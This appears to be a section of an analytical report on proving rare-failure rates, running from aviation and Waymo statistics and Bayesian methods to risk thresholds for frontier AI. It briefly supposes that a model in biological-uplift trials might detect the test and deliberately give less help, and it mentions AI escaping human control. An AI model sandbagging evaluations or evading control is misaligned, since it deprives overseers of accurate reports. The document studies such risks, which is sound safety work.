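Running many units at once shortens the calendar time but doesn't reduce the total operating hours required. At their 2025 pace, the world's commercial jets would take 38 years to fly 3 billion hours. The popular airliner type in the previous section would fly 700 million hours in its career. If a given failure condition never occurred in that time, the record would demonstrate a rate no higher than about one in 230 million hours, which is more than four times the target of one in a billion.

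A system that only just meets its target has a 5% chance of passing this test. A system with half the target failure rate passes about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the target rate passes 74% of the time. A developer can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test that permits one or two failures. The test has to last 4.7 divided by the target rate if one failure is permitted, and 6.3 divided by the target rate if two are.

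Showing that a system misses its target is much quicker than showing that it meets it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A few thousand miles of driving are enough to establish a gap that large.

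### Why better testing does not solve the problem

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to avoid such long tests. They started from a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average, and they thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

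Another possible approach is to extrapolate from debugging. Programs fail less often as programmers remove bugs, and a reliability growth model projects that trend forward. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would reach the required rate after removing 23 bugs, but they would have to test for about 340,000 years to find the last one.

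Debugging slows down because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* with test data from a command and control system. Testing had taken 22 times the average time between failures when that average reached 289 units of running time, and 70 times the average when it reached 1,054 units.

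Combining several separately written programs doesn't avoid the long test either. Such programs often share mistakes, and Butler and Finelli add that no feasible test could show that a particular set doesn't. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and developers who assumed independence would think the system was about 1,000 times safer than it is.

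Systems that seldom have to act and can be tested quickly are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's formula, if a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect one failure at the required rate. They excluded such systems because flight controls handle ten or more inputs per second, but many AI tasks are more like the systems they excluded. For example, a company could test an AI agent on 30 million simulated refund requests in parallel.

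Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. In the refund example, another AI model would probably have to write the requests and mark the results. If that model has the same blind spots as the agent, the agent could pass 30 million tests and still have a failure that happens every day.

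### What aircraft makers do instead

Aircraft makers rely on development rules for software because the committee behind the rules looked for a numerical requirement for software errors and concluded that no available method could give enough confidence in the result.

Makers also choose designs that are easier to trust. Littlewood and Strigini mention keeping designs simple, changing little from one model to the next and separating safety functions from everything else. A mechanical engineer can also build in a margin, such as a bracket that holds three times its expected load. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so it has no comparable load to build a margin against.

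Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable system, and that the industry had collected little evidence of how well its practices worked. They disagreed with some engineers who had cited arguments like theirs to defend the existing rules, saying that regulators are right to certify software without a demonstration if nobody can demonstrate one in a billion. Engineers also had not agreed on what failure rate to expect from software built to a given safety integrity level. An AI developer who cites a development standard as evidence of a failure rate is therefore claiming more than the standard's own users can agree on.

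### Driverless cars: from 275 million miles to the Waymo record

In a 2016 report for RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to do this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites the report's calculation that a fleet with some fatal accidents would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers.

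The test also gets easier to pass as human driving gets more dangerous, because the required distance falls. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the American death rate rose to 1.37 per 100 million miles in 2021. Against that rate, 219 million miles would have been enough.

Waymo has now driven almost the distance in the RAND report. Waymo's data page, *Safety Impact*, lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million through December 2025, so Waymo appears to have driven about 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026.

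Waymo's researchers compare the crashes that the company must report to NHTSA with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on the same kinds of streets in the same cities, excluding freeways. They weight the human figures towards the districts where Waymo drives most, and count crashes regardless of who was at fault. The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Kusano and colleagues. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that in 2024 they found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and in 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes for all 271.3 million miles.

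| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The evidence on serious crashes is strong even though it rests on only three events. A fleet that averaged 7.75 such crashes over this distance would have three or fewer about one time in twenty. If we take the human figure as exact, the reduction demonstrated at 95% confidence is therefore about 87%, or 7.5 times fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo's achieved rate is about 19 times lower than the human rate, which exceeds the tenfold improvement that Families for Safe Streets wants, but the company has not yet demonstrated that improvement at 95% confidence.

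The benchmark matters more for less serious injuries. Waymo's researchers raise the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction also varies by city, from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86. If the company moved cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles, its overall reduction would probably shrink even if the cars drove just as well.

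Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers of newer cars with modern driver assistance, so the difference isn't merely due to Waymo's cars being newer.

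Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which its car was not touched, such as when the car brakes suddenly and two other vehicles collide behind it, because police data would not list the untouched car either. The researchers also mark a crash's severity as unknown until they obtain the police report, so the count of serious crashes may rise. Analysts point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

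None of this shows how Waymo compares on deaths. At the national rate for 2025, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be about a million miles short of showing that it matched them. One death would raise the required distance to 431 million miles, and two would raise it to 572 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because the company's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries and the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

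The fall in serious injuries is still a good reason to expect fewer deaths. If deaths fell by the same 95%, Waymo would have had about 0.15 deaths instead of three. But the mix of crashes has changed. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The share of serious crashes that kill someone may also have risen or fallen.

At its 2026 pace of about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would take more than 20 years to reach 5 billion miles.

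### Letting the reference class fill the gap

When a new system has too little exposure of its own, it is tempting to add the record of the older systems it resembles. Bayesian statistics provides a formal way to do this. The developer states a prior, which is a belief about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Under a common form of prior that Littlewood and Strigini use, the belief works like an imaginary record of a failures in b hours. After x real failures in t hours, the expected rate is

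(a + x) / (b + t)

Suppose a developer starts with an older class of machines' record of one failure in 10 million hours, then runs a new AI system for 100,000 hours without a failure. Adding those hours changes the expected rate to 1 / 10,100,000, which lowers it from 1.00 to 0.99 failures per 10 million hours. The developer may report that "combined evidence" supports a rate below one in 10 million, but 99% of the hours behind that figure come from the older machines. The new system's test alone demonstrates a rate of only about one failure in 33,000 hours.

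The weight of the prior matters as much as its rate. A developer who finds the analogy less convincing might treat it as evidence of 0.01 failures in 100,000 hours instead of 1 failure in 10 million hours, which keeps the same rate but gives it a hundredth of the weight.

| Prior | Expected failures per 10 million hours before the test | After 100,000 hours without a failure | After 100,000 hours with one failure |
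|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10 million hours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 failures in 100,000 hours | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50.5 |

The last column shows that the heavier prior, which gives the older machines their full weight, makes the estimate almost insensitive to failures of the new one. A failure within the first 100,000 hours should alarm anyone who expected one in 10 million hours, yet the estimate only doubles with the heavier prior, compared with a fiftyfold rise with the lighter one.

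The formula is also valid only if the new system is comparable to the old ones. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that it is, and so fails once in 10 million hours, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 10,000 hours instead. A system that bad would almost never run for 100,000 hours without failing, so a failure-free test of that length nearly eliminates the doubt. But if the alternative is one failure in a million hours, the same test reduces the doubt only from 10% to about 9%. A short test can therefore show that the new system is far less reliable than the old ones, but it will usually miss a tenfold difference.

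A developer could instead point to a record of successful projects. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n similar products have all met their targets, and there is no other information to go on, the probability that the next will do so is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. They consider even this optimistic, because engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

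### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues accept that most people can't justify a complete prior, so their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only three numbers from the assessor. The first two are an engineering goal, which is the failure rate the developers were trying to achieve, and the probability that they achieved it. The third is the lowest credible failure rate, which is above zero because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is. Many priors fit these numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

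Suppose a company aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that it has succeeded. The company wants to claim only that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the road test has no deaths, the worst case is that the remaining 10% probability is all for cars slightly more dangerous than human drivers, since these are the hardest unsafe cars to detect.

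The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Cars that met the goal would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without a death, and the slightly dangerous ones would do so about 47% of the time. Driving that far without a death therefore raises the odds by the required factor, so the company needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

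If the assessor is 10% confident at the start, the company needs 476 million miles, more than the RAND report's figure. At 50%, it needs about 273 million, nearly the same as the report's. So the method saves testing only for someone who already has good reason to think the system is much safer than the claim.

The reference class can contribute to that starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90% confidence would require eight successes out of eight. But showing that even one earlier fleet was 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion miles without a death, so nobody can have eight such successes. The confidence would have to come mostly from another source, such as a simple safety system that has no learned components,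 can stop the car, and can be verified by conventional methods.

The method never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test. It also requires a lot of testing after a failure. If there had been one death, a company would need 3.9 billion miles of driving to claim a death rate about 2.6 times lower than that of human drivers, compared with about 1 billion under two standard priors that assume little. An assessor also has to recalculate the worst case for each new question, because the most cautious prior for one question can be too optimistic for another.

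The method is most useful for modest targets. Suppose the refund firm wants to show at most one serious failure in 10,000 tasks, and has good reason to be 90% confident that its agent achieves one in 100,000. It then needs about 8,300 failure-free tasks instead of 30,000.

### "Proven in use" and the next version

Industrial and railway standards let engineers use a product's service history as evidence, which is called a "proven in use" argument. Suppose 5,000 factory controllers have run the same operating system nonstop for a year without a dangerous failure. That is 43.8 million hours, enough to demonstrate a rate below one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the looser boundary of safety integrity level 3. The argument works if someone would have noticed and recorded any dangerous failure, and if a new factory will use the same version in the same way.

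AI developers seldom keep a version unchanged for that long. Zhao and colleagues say a constant failure rate may still be a reasonable approximation across versions if a simple, unchanging safety system prevents most accidents.

They also calculate how much of an old version's record carries over to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the company in the earlier example to claim that the version matches human drivers. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can accept it without further driving. An assessor who is 99% certain would need the new version to drive about 19 million miles of its own without a death, and one who is 80% certain would need about 170 million.

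The last figure is odd, because the old version needed only 69 million miles, starting from zero. The assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version was 100 times safer than human drivers, but gives the new one only an 80% chance of being at least as safe as the old one. The assessor could avoid the extra miles by finding separate grounds for confidence in the new version. The same calculation applies when a company takes unchanged cars to a new city.

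Confidence of 99% may be justified for a small correction but is harder to defend for a retrained model. Even ordinary bug fixes can introduce new bugs, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### What a very large deployment can show

Some AI products get more use than any airliner. If users average five minutes a week, the chatbot in the previous section accumulates 3 billion hours of use in about seven months, so lack of use doesn't prevent us from showing that it fails no more than once per billion hours on average.

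Heavy use lets a company measure common failures accurately. If it checks 100,000 randomly chosen answers and finds 100 wrong, it knows the error rate to within about 20% of its value. If it repeats this every week for each major language, it can notice within days that an update has made the model worse in, say, Portuguese.

Rare failures are harder to measure when people don't notice them. A car crash leaves damaged metal and often a police report, but a user who follows bad medical advice may never learn that it was bad. If the company hears about only one in 1,000 harmful answers, 3 billion hours without a complaint demonstrate only that the rate is no more than one harmful answer per million hours. If nobody knows what share of harmful answers leads to a complaint, a lack of complaints can't be used to calculate a limit on the failure rate.

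A large total can also include very little experience of an unusual situation. If one mile in 100,000 passes the scene of a fire, Waymo's 271.3 million miles include about 2,700 such miles, too few to provide much evidence about serious accidents there. The way people use a system also changes. A billion hours of helping with homework would not show that a chatbot can safely manage people's savings.

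Users bear the risk while the company collects the evidence. If the chatbot's true rate were one serious accident in 10 million hours, the company would discover this rate partway through the test, but about 300 people would be harmed if it continued for the full 3 billion hours.

### If the target cannot be shown

Littlewood and Strigini hold that if nobody can verify that a system meets its safety requirements, it should go into service only with an open admission of limited confidence, or not at all. A developer who cannot verify this should change the claim or the use of the system rather than rely on the reference class for the missing evidence.

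Suppose a company has an AI system that sets the dose on a hospital drug pump. Its target is one dangerous dose in 10 million hours, and it has run for 100,000 hours in realistic trials without giving one. The simplest option is for the company to claim only the rate that the trials demonstrate, one in 33,000 hours, and ask the hospital whether that is acceptable. The hospital then has to decide openly how much risk to accept, which it could not do if the company claimed one in 10 million. British nuclear guidance took a similar approach when it told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

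If the hospital finds a rate of one in 33,000 hours too high, it can restrict the pump to drugs whose overdoses staff can easily treat. A target of one in 30,000 might be reasonable for those drugs, and the company has already shown that the pump meets it.

Independent protection can close a much larger gap. Suppose a separate limiter with fixed rules blocks dangerous doses and fails to do so once in 300 times. If its failures are independent of the model's, a dangerous dose reaches a patient about once in 10 million hours. Showing that the limiter fails this rarely takes about 900 successful tests, compared with 30 million failure-free hours for the model alone. The tests should use dangerous doses that the model has proposed, because those may be the ones the limiter is most likely to miss. The limiter also needs its own source for the patient's weight, since a wrong entry in a shared record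 would cause errors in both.

The company can also deploy the system in stages, so that it gathers more evidence before many patients depend on the system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version called "confidence bootstrapping", which bases each stage on a cautious estimate of the chance of avoiding failure for a limited period ahead. In a simpler version, each stage lasts as long as all the earlier use combined. The company should then expect at most three dangerous doses per stage, even at the highest rate consistent with the record so far.

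It would take nine such stages to pass 30 million hours, and the company should plan for a failure before then. Littlewood and Strigini show that, if the only evidence is a system's failure-free record, it has an even chance of running for that long again without failing. By the same formula, the pump has about a 1 in 300 chance of getting from 100,000 hours to 30 million without a dangerous dose. During the early stages, a nurse should therefore confirm every dose before the pump delivers it, and the company should count each dangerous dose the nurse stops as a failure of the model.

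## Limits for general-purpose AI and catastrophic harm

A hospital drug pump can harm one patient at a time, and doctors know what dose is dangerous. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, have no such natural limits. Developers and governments worry that these models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that an AI system could escape human control. Reactor and airline regulators have dealt with rare disasters for decades, so people who want a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe often start with the limits those regulators use.

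### Borrowing a number or an institution

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation and British nuclear power as industries with explicit limits. British nuclear guidance treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". The review also says, incorrectly, that the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The agency's one-in-a-billion limit applies to individual failure conditions.

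Zamalloa-Chion uses a collection of such figures to argue that many people are too comfortable with probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives. They include American rules for rocket launches, which limit the overall risk to the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch and the risk to the most endangered person to 1 in a million.

Applying these limits directly to AI can easily give absurd results. Suppose a regulator applies aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour to catastrophes that would kill a billion people. For a single AI system that runs nonstop, this allows a chance of about 1 in 114,000 per year, or an average of 8,760 deaths a year. If the regulator instead counts every hour that people spend with the chatbot in the earlier example, 5.2 billion hours a year, the limit allows about five such catastrophes a year. The limit works for aircraft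 because an airliner carries a few hundred people and the world's jets fly far fewer than 5.2 billion hours a year.

Many proposals in the 2026 debate copy the older industries' institutions without setting a failure rate. Ziosi and colleagues describe calls for independent auditors, compulsory monitoring after release, and oversight of models that a company uses only internally, based on how regulators treat reactor research and new medical devices. An accident investigator does the same job whether the limit is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Voluntary databases of AI incidents already imitate aviation's reporting systems, and a government could make reporting compulsory without choosing a failure rate.

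Safety cases are a partial exception. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Some researchers want developers to use safety cases to argue that the probability of a catastrophe is below an acceptable limit, which somebody still has to choose.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made an early case for explicit limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a level of likelihood and severity of harm beyond which a developer may not develop or deploy a model. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper recommended stating limits on misuse as expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. These limits were meant to guide developers in setting capability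 thresholds, rather than to determine directly whether a model is released.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Developers prefer such thresholds because they can test what a model is able to do now, but can't test how likely it is to contribute to a future attack.

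The same ability can carry very different risks. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into company networks, but anyone can use the first and only 50 vetted security firms can use the second. A capability threshold does not distinguish between them, and it does not reflect changes outside the model, such as a rise in the number of criminals who want to use it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons for stating the tolerated risk. A developer that doesn't state a level of risk still chooses one through its safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that choice. And if the developer later accepts more risk, nobody has an earlier figure to compare it with.

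Lawmakers have so far set risk thresholds that specify the size of a harm but not its probability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Another weakness of capability thresholds is that their wording can be too vague for outsiders to predict how a company will apply them. In April 2026, Anthropic said that under a literal reading of its stricter weapons threshold, "many models already" gave significant help to people trying to make novel chemical and biological weapons. The company thought this reading missed the risk it had in mind, concluded that its new model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording.

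### Marginal risk

Developers also judge models by marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers don't agree on the baseline. Some compare a model with human performance or with the world at an earlier date, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

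Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and company A releases a model that raises it to 1 in 500. Company B then releases an equally capable model. B's model would double the risk in a world without AI, but it adds none once A's model is available. Whichever company releases second could therefore defend its release by saying that its model adds no risk.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than its predecessor, ten releases could raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level, even though each one met the limit. Medical devices can get worse in the same way when reviewers compare each new device only with the previous one.

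Stelling and colleagues found clauses of this kind in OpenAI's framework and in version 2.2 of Anthropic's, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

Ziosi and colleagues compare marginal risk with GAMAB, the French rule that a new transport system must be at least as good overall as existing ones. The comparison makes marginal risk look better than it is. A new metro line usually removes some of the old risk by replacing journeys on older transport, whereas a new AI model adds to the models already available and leaves their risk in place.

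Still, marginal risk indicates whether withholding a model would prevent any harm, which an absolute limit does not. If every criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding one more protects almost nobody. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others' models, so someone has to add up the risk from all of them.

### How developers' frameworks scored

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, where developers agreed to say which risks they would find intolerable. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives the overall scores and three of the criteria for setting a tolerated risk.

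| Developer | Overall score | Describes the harm it will not tolerate | Combines that harm with a probability | Justifies departures from other industries' risk norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
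| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The last criterion is whether a developer justifies and documents any significant departure from the risks that other industries tolerate, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. It makes up less than 1% of the overall score, so it hardly affects the ranking. Another reason for the zeros is that no framework states a tolerated risk as a probability multiplied by a severity. Without such a limit, a developer has no departure to justify.

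OpenAI and xAI came closest to specifying the severity of the harm they want to limit. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its limit for misuse, xAI mentions more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company states an acceptable probability for such harm.

A developer could meet the criterion without adopting the risk limit used for nuclear reactors. For example, it could say that it accepts ten times the risk of a nuclear plant because it expects its model to speed up medical research, and show the calculation so that critics can check it.

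The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. But the assessment's standards are at least partly achievable, since a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

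### A common threshold for cyber misuse

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' separate thresholds with common minimum ones. For misuse, they calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They then add up the harm that AI contributes across all types of attack.

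One estimate of the harm from phishing assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion. It also assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add 20% more attempts if the public could use it, and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed. That makes 1.92 million more successes and $19.2 billion more harm. Including nine other types of attack brings the added harm to $67.9 billion a year. This figure depends heavily on who can use the model.

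| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download and modify | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with the $1 billion in the Californian law. To get below that amount, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

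The inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, except for a very uncertain outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. The conclusion about public release holds even if that estimate is far off. At $100 billion, the bottom of its range, the added harm would still be $13.6 billion. The figure for vetted customers is much less reliable because it depends on guesses about how well vetting works.

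The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from phishing, common malware and similar crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

The comparison with $1 billion is a bigger problem, because the Californian figure is for a single incident, while the $67.9 billion comes mostly from a vast number of small crimes, as the researchers acknowledge. One billion dollars is only 0.2% of the assumed cost of cybercrime. The similarity to the 0.1% of background risk that American regulators allow for reactors is a coincidence. A 0.2% limit would be very strict for a general-purpose technology. Few people would call email a catastrophic risk, though it probably adds more than 0.2% to cybercrime.

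The dollar figure does little to identify dangerous models either. By the same method, a model that could not carry out a complete attack on a corporate network would still add $49.9 billion. The researchers therefore propose a common threshold that would require stronger safeguards for any model able to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a fixed computing budget. Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview six times. The threshold would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5 under its own policy, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross.

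To avoid relying on one lucky run, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval it specifies, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which the proposal requires evaluators to fix in advance but does not specify. Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence of safety, since at 95% confidence they show only that the success rate is below about 26%.

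### Why the biological evidence was too thin

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but don't put numbers into it. Criminals attempt cyberattacks every day, so researchers can check estimates against police reports and insurance claims. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no usable data on how often they are attempted, how often they succeed or how many people they typically kill.

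Tests of AI models only partly fill the gap. The researchers divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and find that most tests measure knowledge needed for the early stages. No test meets all three of these criteria: it covers the whole process, it still separates strong models from weak ones, and several independent groups have checked it.

The results from broader trials also conflict. A RAND study in 2024 found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams with AI and those of teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio rose to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both changes could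 be noise. A model might also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

The researchers argue that help with the early stages of an attack may make little difference while the practical stages remain hard. Their formula only partly supports this. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of completing the planning stage and a 5% chance of completing each of two practical stages, which makes the overall chance of success 1 in 1,000. If AI raises the first chance to 80%, the overall chance doubles to 1 in 500, and so does the expected harm. A better argument is that planning has less room to improve. Perfect planning would multiply the overall chance by 2.5, while perfect help with one practical stage would multiply it by 20. The researchers cite evidence that AI design tools and laboratory automation are already lowering the practical barriers.

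For AI that speeds up AI research, they drop expected harm as a measure, because nobody has the experience needed to estimate it. Their threshold is AI progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They estimate that progress at Anthropic up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the trend. A regulator could use this threshold to detect that something unusual is happening, but it doesn't limit the probability of any harm.

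### One expected loss and many permitted probabilities

Even if a regulator settled on a tolerable expected loss, the permitted probability would depend on how many people the catastrophe might kill. A regulator that tolerates an average of one death a year could permit an event that kills 100 people once in 100 years, but one that kills a billion only once in a billion years. The table also shows the permitted frequencies for 200 deaths a year, roughly the average number killed in airliner accidents worldwide, and for a stricter rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer.

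| Deaths in the event | Average of 1 death a year | Average of 200 deaths a year | 100 times rarer for every tenfold rise in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 per year | 2 per year | 1 in 100 per year |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 million billion |

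In the first two columns of probabilities, the limit for a billion deaths is 10 million times lower than the limit for 100. Under the stricter rule, it is 100 trillion times lower. A limit from an industry whose accidents kill hundreds therefore can't be applied unchanged to catastrophes that kill a billion, even if everyone agrees that a death counts the same in both.

The regulator also has to divide the limit among developers. If 12 companies each build models that could cause four kinds of catastrophe, each company's limit for each kind must be 1/48 of the total. Aviation authorities handled the same problem by assuming a hundred failure conditions per aircraft. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers, in their frameworks, mostly judge each risk separately and say little about the total. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, or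 whether lower risks elsewhere could offset it.

### Where the analogy with reactors and airliners fails

Reactor and airline regulators can compare their limits with a record of accidents, however short. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and the limits are meant to prevent the catastrophes that would create one. Showing with 95% confidence that a catastrophe happens less than once in a billion years would take about 3 billion years without a catastrophe.

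Expert judgment is a poor substitute, because experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% likely if the first were right and almost certain if the second were, so those years would do little to show who was right. A regulator who trusts both equally gets an average of about 1 in 200, and would get almost the same average if the second expert had said 1 in a billion.

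The harm from an AI catastrophe also has no clear upper bound. An airliner crash can kill the people on board and some on the ground, so engineers know roughly how bad the worst case is. With AI, the least likely outcomes can account for most of the expected loss. A 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected loss of 10 deaths, but a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8,000. A developer who analysed only the first outcome would miss nearly all of the expected loss.

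The analogy also fails for deliberate misuse. Aviation's calculations exclude sabotage, but misuse is one of the main dangers of a frontier model. Attackers can keep trying, and they learn from failure. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The probability of harm then depends on how many people want to cause it, which a developer can't measure in a laboratory.

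Finally, an AI catastrophe could harm people who never used AI or lived near a data centre. Older industries often set stricter limits for people who have not chosen a risk. The American launch rules in Zamalloa-Chion's collection allow ten times as much risk for the most endangered worker as for the most endangered member of the public. In a global catastrophe, nearly everyone is a member of the public, and most of them live outside the country whose government would set the limit.

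### Using rough numbers to find inconsistencies

These objections apply mainly to estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and less to comparing the probabilities people say they would accept.

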